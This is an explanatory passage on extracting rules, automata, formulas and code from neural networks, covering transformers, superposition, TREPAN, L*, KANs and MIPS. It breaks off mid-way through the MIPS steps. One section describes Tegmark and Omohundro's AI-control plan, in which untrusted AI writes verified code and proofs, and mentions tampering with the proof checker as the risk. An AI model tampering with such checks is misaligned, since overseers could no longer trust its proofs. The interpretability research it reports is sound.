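# Converting neural networks into symbolic or readable models, and whether the methods can keep pace with AI progress

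## What it means to convert a neural network into a readable model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers. Engineers write the outline of the program and a training procedure that sets the numbers. The trained network may translate Finnish or write working software even though its developers cannot identify which part does so. Converting a network into a readable model means turning it into something that behaves the same way and that a person can follow, such as a list of rules, a formula, a page of ordinary program code, or another network with far fewer connections. Some researchers instead try to train networks that are readable from the start.

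Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared making neural networks readable to turning a compiled program back into source code. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a compiled program came from source code that somebody wrote and understood, whereas nobody knows whether a large trained network has a short, readable equivalent.

### Weights, activations and training

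The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its output, called an activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and so an activation of 0. A network arranges its neurons in layers, and one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs.

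A network's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and record every activation exactly. The difficulty is interpreting these billions of numbers.

Training lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are but not how readable the network is. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss on one prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the average loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called compute. Developers use it to train larger models because loss falls along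 a fairly regular curve as models grow.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in the order the computation runs.

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a vector (a list of $d$ numbers), called the token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and looks up the embedding of each token in the input. It also needs the order of the tokens, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens but mean different things. Early designs add a second vector, called the position embedding, for each place in the sequence. Many newer designs encode position during the attention step instead.

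The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, but the stream does no computing itself. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

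Attention moves information from one position to another. Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel. For the current position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key sets how much of each value the head brings over:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

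Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head with a large $a_{ij}$ on "keys" could move the information that the subject is plural to the last position, where the model chooses between "is" and "are".

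The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and contain the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron $u$ has a fixed output vector $w_u$, and the layer's output is $\sum_u n_u w_u$, where $n_u$ is the neuron's activation. Even Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

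Before each of these steps, layer normalization rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. This stabilises training but complicates writing the model out as a formula, because dividing by the spread makes each component's effect depend on all the others. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

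Each attention head and MLP layer in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. With the normalization held fixed, the logits are therefore a sum with one term for each component, which gives researchers a starting point for decomposing the model.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading a network neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. According to the LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, when OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

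The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

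Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A ReLU with a small negative offset removes that false signal. This fails if two features on either side of a third occur together, since the one between them then registers at 0.62, but rare features seldom coincide. The method works much better in more dimensions, because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, while the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses these nearly perpendicular directions has many more features than neurons, so most neurons take part in several features.

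In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in all four families of openly available language models they examined. In their toy model, stronger superposition also came with lower loss at a given width. If that carries over to large models, superposition is part of what makes networks so capable for their size, and removing it will make them larger or less capable.

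Superposition is still a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether it is true of networks or only a useful way to think about them. Results from 2026 are also more favourable to neurons than earlier ones were. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects, and reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly with about 200 MLP neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as the artificial features that researchers train to replace neurons. Over its full range of activation, however, a neuron still mixes meanings. Neurons therefore seem to be decent units for explaining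 some behaviours but poor ones for reading a whole model.

### Explaining a network afterwards, or building one to be read

A post hoc explanation is made after training, for a network that wasn't designed to be readable. LIME, a well-known post hoc technique, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A network is inherently interpretable if people can read its own structure without a separate explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish the two. In an inherently interpretable network, the readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the output.

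Post hoc explanations of a network can be wrong. One example is the sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. A dictionary of 16 million directions left out information that GPT-4 uses. When OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on the rewritten activations, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, as Sharkey and colleagues report.

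Conversion falls between the two ideas. It starts from a trained, unreadable network, as a post hoc explanation does, but it produces a model that can run by itself. If people deploy the converted model and retire the original, they can read the model that makes the decisions, and a mismatch between the two matters only if it removes or changes an ability. If the original stays in service, the converted model is only an explanation of it, and every mismatch will mislead readers.

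Researchers have taken three routes:

- **Convert a trained network into symbols.** The product is a symbolic model, written in discrete expressions such as rules, formulas or code. Work of this kind goes back to the rule extraction of the 1990s. Programmers can run, test and edit the result with ordinary tools, provided the chosen language can express what the network learned.
- **Convert a trained network into a more readable network.** The product, a replacement model, still consists of weights and activations, but with fewer connections or clearer units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for example, coupled an ordinary language model to a second one with few nonzero weights, through trained maps that translate between their activations.
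- **Train a readable network from the start.** Developers impose a constraint during training, such as forcing nearly all weights to zero or making each prediction pass through concepts with human names. There is no original to misrepresent. The price is a new training run, usually with a compute penalty: the readable model needs more computation than an ordinary one of equal capability.

### Fidelity, size and coverage

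Fidelity is how closely a converted model reproduces the original network's behaviour. The simplest measure is match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same output. Match accuracy is easy to confuse with accuracy on the task. Suppose a network classifies 100 images and gets 90 right. Copy A agrees with it on 95 images, including all ten that the network gets wrong. Copy B agrees on only 90 because it corrects all the network's errors, so it has lower fidelity than Copy A even though it classifies every image correctly.

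| | Correct answers | Same answer as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 90 | 100 |
| Copy A | 85 | 95 |
| Copy B | 100 | 90 |

Copy A's five disagreements with the network fall on images that the network classified correctly, so Copy A gets those wrong and scores 85. Copy B is the better classifier, but Copy A is more useful for learning where the network will fail, because it reproduces all ten of the network's failures and Copy B reproduces none. As with any such score, Copy A's agreement score of 95 holds only for inputs similar to those in the test.

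A language model outputs a probability for every token, so researchers often compare the copy with the original using a graded measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives token $t$ probability $p(t)$ and the copy gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

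The size of a readable model matters as well as its fidelity, because a table that lists every test input with the network's output matches the network perfectly on those inputs but explains nothing. Depending on the method, size may mean the number of rules, lines of code, neurons or connections. These counts can't be compared directly, since fifty rules and fifty connections are not equally hard to follow. Size is also an imperfect measure of readability, because even a short formula can be hard to understand.

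Coverage is the share of the original's behaviour that the readable object accounts for. Many results concern a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that suffices for one behaviour, and a good account of one circuit may leave the rest of the model unexplained. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report a case with all three measures in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that work together and found six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the word after "an" begin with a vowel. Switching off those six badly disrupted the model's predictions, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 from normal. When they instead kept those six, along with four neurons that are active on a large share of all text, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers,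 the divergence was 0.053.

That is tiny and has excellent fidelity, but coverage is low. Across thousands of such groups, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. They caution that a better search might find more.

### The question of timing

A method may do well on all three measures with a small model and still take too long to extend to frontier models, the most capable systems. These models have the widest use and could do the most harm, and developers keep replacing them. A technique that needs years to progress from a toy network to a model of last year's size will always describe systems that people no longer worry about. A survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues found that most readable-by-design language models had been tested only at small or moderate scale.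 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping their sparse networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, on the order of a hundredth of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B, and thought such networks "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". For the safety of advanced AI, whether readable methods are catching up with frontier models, and which methods are doing so, matters more than how elegant their results on small models are.

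## Rules, automata and formulas extracted from small networks

The first neural networks that researchers tried to convert into rules often had only a few dozen neurons, but people still found them unreadable. Early methods treated each neuron as a switch that is either on or off, and listed the combinations of inputs that turned it on. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik wrote in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that the resulting rule sets were usually far too complex to understand, and proposed ignoring the neurons.

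### Decision trees

Their program, TREPAN, uses the trained network as an oracle: it can submit any input and record how the network classifies it. From these answers it grows a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests in which every path ends at a leaf that names a class. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training examples and replace the true labels with the network's answers, so that the tree will imitate the network, mistakes included.
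2. Choose the leaf where another test could raise fidelity most. TREPAN scores each leaf $n$ as $\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$, where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 80% of them scores 0.08. A leaf that receives 5% and agrees on half scores only 0.025, even though it is much less accurate.
3. Generate extra inputs that pass every test on the way to that leaf, and have the network label them. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples for every test it adds.
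4. Find the best test of a single feature, then try to widen it into an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold. A test for heart disease might require any two of chest pain, high blood pressure and age over 60.
5. Stop splitting a leaf when the network almost certainly gives nearly everything there the same class. Stop growing the tree when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

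They tested TREPAN on four tasks, using networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. For comparison, they grew trees directly from the training data with C4.5, a standard program at the time.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
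| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On every task, the trees TREPAN extracted from the networks were more accurate than the C4.5 trees. In the protein-coding task, the C4.5 tree had 155 tests and the TREPAN tree had 10. So the network had learned something that a tree could express but that C4.5 didn't learn from the data alone.

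The trees are less impressive as accounts of the network. The promoter tree is only three percentage points less accurate than its network, but it gives a different answer from the network on one input in seven. The trees are also small partly because of the 15-test limit, and Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that high fidelity may require very large trees in some domains. When TREPAN generates inputs, it draws each feature separately, so it can produce patients with combinations of symptoms that never occur, and then use tests to match the network's behaviour on them.

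Trees and rules are still the most common product of this kind of research. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combine deep learning with symbols for explanation. Only 79 extract symbols from a trained network. Work of this kind has levelled off since 2020, while work on networks with built-in symbols has grown. Stan and colleagues also found few studies with human subjects, so there is little evidence on how well people understand the extracted rules.

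### Automata from recurrent networks

A decision tree of this kind needs a fixed list of features, which a sentence doesn't have. Before transformers, the usual network for text was the recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its state, after each one. A deterministic finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, but it has only a finite set of states. A table gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol, and the automaton accepts or rejects a string depending on the state it ends in.

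*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) converted RNNs into automata with L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* reconstructs an unknown automaton from answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct, and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

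Take a network that correctly computes parity, accepting a string of bits when it contains an even number of 1s. L\* starts with the empty string, extends it by one symbol at a time, and records the network's answers:

| String | Does the network accept it? |
|---|---|
| (empty) | yes |
| 0 | yes |
| 1 | no |
| 10 | no |
| 11 | yes |

The answer for "0" matches the answer for the empty string, so L\* provisionally puts both in one state. The answer for "1" differs, so L\* adds a second state. From that state, adding a 0 leaves the answer unchanged and adding a 1 switches it back. Both states now have a transition for each symbol, so L\* proposes a two-state automaton in which 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 flips it. L\* has used five membership queries, and the equivalence query confirms that the automaton is correct.

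Now suppose the network counts correctly up to five 1s but rejects every string with six or more. The same five queries lead to the same two-state automaton. Only an equivalence query can expose the difference, by returning 111111, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. L\* then adds columns to its table, recording the answers for each string followed by various endings, and separates states that had looked alike. The exact automaton for this network has six states: one for each count of 1s from zero to four, and one for five or more, where the network rejects everything. A small flaw in the network can make the exact automaton much larger than the one for the rule it was meant to learn. If the network failed only from a hundred 1s onwards, the exact automaton would need a hundred states.

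*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that L\* always finds the smallest finite automaton that reproduces the behaviour, provided that one exists and both kinds of query are answered correctly. The number of steps grows polynomially. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are the main practical obstacle, according to *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019). An RNN's state is a vector of real numbers, so there is no finite list of states to check against the proposed automaton. Angluin also described a version that replaces equivalence queries with random tests, but random strings seldom reveal rare disagreements between the network and the automaton.

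Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query by building a second, cruder automaton from the network's state vectors. They start by treating all vectors as one region, then explore this automaton alongside the one proposed by L\*. When two strings end in the same region but in different states of the L\* automaton, there must be a suffix that the L\* automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. The program appends this suffix to both strings and runs them through the network. If the L\* automaton classifies either extended string differently from the network, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it in two. When the program finds no more counterexamples, the two automata agree with each other, but this doesn't prove that either matches the network.

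The method worked very well on clean networks. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. One of these grammars is close to the parity example. It accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states, and for 36 of them extracted exactly the language the network was meant to learn. An older method, which divides each dimension of the state vector into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

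Other networks had perfect scores on their training and test sets but yielded large and sometimes inaccurate automata. One was supposed to recognise simple email addresses, but it also accepted "25.net". Before running out of time, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. Another network was supposed to accept strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them, a rule which seven states can express. It also accepted "aca11", and after 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states. A network for simple lists in JSON, a common data format, led to an automaton with 441 states. In some cases the cruder automaton grew past 30,000 states.

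The 118-state automaton was hard to read but faithful to its network, agreeing with it on the whole training set and on more than 99.9% of sampled strings. Weiss and colleagues argue that because their method adds a state only when a real input requires it, a huge automaton is evidence that the network learned something more complicated than the intended rule. That makes extraction a good way to find bugs, and here it found several that a 2,000-string test set had missed, but it doesn't help much with understanding the buggy network.

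Later researchers applied the approach to transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses L\* to extract Moore machines, which are automata that give an output in every state. It describes equivalence queries as generally intractable for transformers too. MIPS, a program that turns recurrent networks into Python code, combines automata with a search for formulas.

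### Formulas from a graph network

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. A typical program combines operations such as addition, division and logarithms at random, scores the resulting expressions for accuracy and brevity, and builds new candidates from the best ones. The number of possible expressions grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) ran such a program on raw simulations of several interacting particles, and it returned meaningless formulas.

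Cranmer and colleagues first trained a neural network, then used its structure to divide the search for a formula. In a graph network, one learned function takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that arrive at each particle, and a second learned function turns the total into an acceleration. Similarly, in Newtonian mechanics, the forces from other particles add up and the total determines the acceleration. After training, the researchers fitted a formula to each learned function separately. If each search covers a billion candidates, two separate searches cover two billion, while a joint search would cover a billion billion.

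Whether this worked depended on how many numbers the network used in its messages. The standard network had messages of 100 numbers, and symbolic regression recovered the force law in none of eight simulated systems. It recovered the law in all eight when a bottleneck limited the messages to as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions (two or three), and in six when the messages kept 100 numbers but a penalty pushed unneeded ones towards zero.

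The standard network predicted about as well as the others. For springs in two dimensions, its error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the bottleneck version. But its messages had almost no correlation with the true forces, so a network that predicts well can't necessarily be converted into symbolic form. Here the conversion depended on a constraint during training, and in the bottleneck version the researchers chose that constraint because they already knew how many components a force has.

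Cranmer and colleagues also recorded how the error fell as the formula grew. These are some candidate formulas for one component of the message in a simulation where attraction weakens in proportion to distance. $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements between two particles, $r$ is the distance between them, and $m_2$ is the mass of the attracting particle.

| Complexity | Formula | Mean error |
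|---|---|---|
| 6 | $-8.71\,\Delta x / r$ | 68.3 |
| 8 | $-34.8\,\Delta x / r^2$ | 31.2 |
| 10 | $-15.6\,m_2 \Delta x / r^2$ | 7.93 |
| 14 | $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2 \Delta x) / r^2$ | 2.48 |
| 16 | $(4.59\,m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\,m_2 \Delta x) / r^2$ | 0.466 |
| 22 | $(4.53\,m_2 \Delta y - 1.53\,\Delta x - 15.0\,m_2 \Delta x) / r^2 - 0.209$ | 0.378 |

The formula of complexity 16 has the form of the true law. It mixes $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ because the network need not use the same axes as the simulation. Increasing the complexity from 14 to 16 cuts the error by a factor of five, while adding another six units removes only about a fifth of the remaining error. Cranmer and colleagues chose formulas by the sharpest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of complexity, a method that works only when there is a sharp drop.

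They then tried a problem with no known answer, which was to predict how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the properties of its neighbours. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. They also tested the method by withholding the densest fifth of the clumps during training. On those clumps, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was therefore more accurate than the network on dense clumps, where their predictions differed. That is an excellent result for cosmology, but anyone using the formula to predict the network's behaviour on dense clumps would have been misled.

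### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are designed to make formulas easier to extract. An ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP) has plain weights on its connections and the same fixed curve in every neuron. In a KAN, as defined by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *KAN*, each connection has its own trainable curve, and the neurons only add. Each curve has one input and one output, so a person can plot and inspect it.

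The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded region can be written with addition and functions of a single variable, here called $F$ and $h$:

$$f = F_1(s_1) + F_2(s_2) + \dots + F_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}), \qquad \text{where } s_j = h_{j1}(x_1) + \dots + h_{jn}(x_n)$$

For example, the product of two variables can be written using only sums, differences, squares and a constant factor, as $xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$. The theorem had a poor reputation in machine learning because the one-variable functions it relies on can be too jagged to learn. Liu and colleagues kept the idea but allowed any number of layers instead of two, hoping that most functions people care about could then be built from smooth curves. Each curve is a spline, a smooth line made of short polynomial pieces, and a finer grid of pieces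 makes it more accurate.

Liu and colleagues show how to extract a formula from a trained KAN, using data generated from $f(x,y) = \exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$. They start with a network with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. During training they add two penalties to the loss, one on the average magnitude of all the curves and one, based on entropy, that favours a few large curves over many small ones. When pruning, they keep a hidden node only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have an average magnitude above 0.01. This leaves one hidden node and three curves.

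The next step is to snap the curves to known functions. The user looks at the plots, or at suggestions from the software, and guesses that the three curves are a sine, a square and an exponential. A curve may be a shifted or stretched version of the function, so for each guess $g$ the software fits four constants:

$$\text{output} \approx c\,g(a \cdot \text{input} + b) + d$$

The program searches over a grid of values for $a$ and $b$, and finds $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. Training then continues, changing only these constants. If the loss falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the guesses were right. In this example, the program prints $1.0e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}$, which is the original function.

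Even when the data come from a short formula made of functions in the software's library, which is about the easiest case possible, a compact result may be hard to recognise. For the relativistic rule for adding velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, Liu and colleagues designed a five-layer KAN by hand, and automatic pruning found one with two layers. The shorter version works because the expression equals $\tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$. Physicists know this identity, but a reader who doesn't would see two unfamiliar curves and an addition.

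KAN 2.0, a later version by members of the same group, adds nodes that multiply, so a product no longer has to be built from squares (*SW-KAN*, 2026). But an accurate KAN need not contain recognisable functions. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that nothing in ordinary training pushes the curves towards simple expressions. It proposes a separate measure of how well symbols fit the curves, and includes candidate functions in the network during training instead of fitting them afterwards. The bottleneck in the graph network takes the same approach. Reviewers still present KANs mainly as a tool for science. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the rediscovery of known physical equations as its example of what symbolic regression on a KAN can do.

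### KANs against ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues reported that, on one differential equation, a small KAN was 100 times more accurate than an MLP with 100 times as many parameters. They said the comparison might be unfair because the true solution was a formula and KANs are good at formulas. Their KANs also typically took ten times longer to train than MLPs.

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) ran a broader test, giving both kinds of network either the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets, with no clear winner on the other text dataset. KANs did better overall only at fitting formulas, where they won seven of eight tasks with equal parameters but were roughly level with MLPs with equal computation.

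Yu and colleagues then replaced the MLPs' fixed curves with splines. The modified MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula task. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the splines rather than from the separate curve on each connection that makes a KAN readable.

In a newer study, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on 12 tabular datasets. KANs were more accurate on nine, and their average accuracy over all 12 was 1.8 percentage points higher. On most tasks, though, the researchers matched layer widths rather than parameter counts, and on those tasks the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. On a dataset of mushrooms, the KAN took 629 seconds to train and the MLP took two. The result is useful to someone choosing between default settings, but it doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues, whose comparison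 is the better guide to what the architecture itself contributes.

None of these experiments puts a KAN inside a language model. Liu and colleagues had mentioned transformers as a motivation, because MLP layers hold most of a transformer's weights, but the text tests by Yu and colleagues used small classifiers, and the largest KAN that Toledo and colleagues trained had about 746,000 parameters. These experiments leave open how KANs perform with billions of parameters. The amount of computation would be an obstacle. By the formula that Yu and colleagues derived from the original software, one connection with a cubic spline on five intervals takes about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with two for an ordinary weight. To make up for that, a KAN would have to be far smaller than the MLP it replaced, or its software far more efficient.

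### Why these methods stayed small

Large numbers of inputs are a problem for every method here. TREPAN's widest task had 64 features. L\* uses a table with a row for every combination of state and symbol, and the largest alphabet that Weiss and colleagues describe had 38 symbols. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a two-state automaton would need 100,000 rows. Cranmer and colleagues avoided the problem by training a network that split the computation into functions of a few variables. This was possible because physical forces act between pairs of particles, and nobody has a comparable way to split up English.

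Continuous states are also difficult to convert because an automaton has to group an RNN's vectors into a finite number of states, which isn't enough for some tasks. For example, an automaton would need at least one state for every depth to recognise correctly nested parentheses at any depth. Weiss and colleagues extracted a series of automata from a network trained on this task, each correct to one level deeper than the last, and reached a depth of eight. Transformers are even less suited to this method because attention can draw on the vectors at all earlier positions, so the information available to it grows with the text.

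The size of a faithful description also depends heavily on the language used to write it. An automaton can compute parity with two states, however long the string. A decision tree that tests one bit at a time has to test every bit on every path, so it needs $2^n - 1$ tests for $n$ bits, or 1,023 for ten bits and about a million for twenty. An algebraic formula needs one factor per bit. A researcher who picked trees would conclude that a parity network was extremely complicated.

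When the language suits what the network learned, fidelity rises steeply and then levels off, as it did for the force law at complexity 16. When it doesn't, or the network learned a rule with many small exceptions, each gain in fidelity requires more tests, states or terms, and somebody has to decide where to stop. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 tests and accepted that one of their trees would disagree with its network on one input in seven. Weiss and colleagues let the automaton grow to 118 states for a rule that needs only seven.

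## Turning recurrent networks into Python code, and the plan to verify it

Program code can express anything that a decision tree, an automaton or a formula can, and engineers have long experience of proving things about it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a plan for controlling advanced AI that relies on both facts. Developers would train neural networks, extract what the networks had learned as code, prove that the code meets a set of requirements, and run the code instead of the networks.

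Producing a verified program requires discovering an algorithm, writing a specification (an exact statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do), writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro thought that machine learning was already better than people at discovering algorithms in areas such as translation. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. The bottleneck was coding and proof. Experts had verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with enormous effort, so the plan depended on AI doing most of the coding and proof.

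### Learning with a network, running without one

Training can improve a network in tiny steps because its output changes smoothly with its weights. By contrast, changing one character in a Python program usually breaks it, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Networks are therefore far better at learning, but this advantage ends after training, when the network is just one way of running a calculation on parallel hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that the power of neural networks comes from their "differentiability", not their "inscrutability", and that replacing a network with equivalent software shouldn't reduce performance.

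They are right about learning, but the claim about performance assumes that an equivalent program of manageable size exists. One does for addition, but nobody has shown that one does for a language model. Tegmark (2023) gave one reason for optimism in *Provably Safe AI*, a short December talk. He predicted that most of a large language model's trillion or so parameters will turn out to store facts, and that engineers could move the facts into a database and prove things about the small part that holds algorithms. He mentioned finding a map of the world inside Meta's Llama 2, but gave no measurement of how the parameters divide between facts and algorithms.

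Under the plan, an untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, as long as it can't tamper with the proof checker. This works because a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python.

They also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the proof that a machine is safe might be far too long for anyone to find, and the theorem applies only to harms that somebody has defined formally.

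Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. In the first, an AI writes down what it knows, much as a physicist writes down the laws that govern a thrown ball. They worry that converting all of a system's knowledge this way may take at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people in all areas, because humans are the only species that can do it fairly well. If so, the method would work only once AGI existed, which some researchers think is too late. In the second, a separate AI studies the trained network from outside and extracts its algorithm.

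### How MIPS extracts a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, made a first attempt at extraction from outside. Tegmark was one of the researchers. Their program, MIPS, starts with a recurrent network of the form

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $h_i$ is the network's state, $y_i$ is its output, and $f$ and $g$ are small multilayer perceptrons. MIPS then works without human help:

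1. Find the smallest network that learns the task. MIPS ranks about 75 million possible shapes by the size of the state and the width and depth of $f$ and $g$. It trains five networks of one shape from different random weights, and moves to larger shapes until a network gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples. Then it searches back down for the smallest shape that still works.
2. Normalize the weights. If $f$ is linear and multiplies the old state by a matrix $W$, a network that stores $Ah$ instead of $h$ and uses $AWA^{-1}$ instead of $W$ can give exactly the same outputs, for any invertible matrix $A$. Training ends at an arbitrary one of these equivalent networks, which is partly why the weights look random. MIPS picks an $A$ that makes the numbers in the state affect each other as little as possible. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
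3. Run the network on its training examples, record every state, and group the states that nearly coincide.
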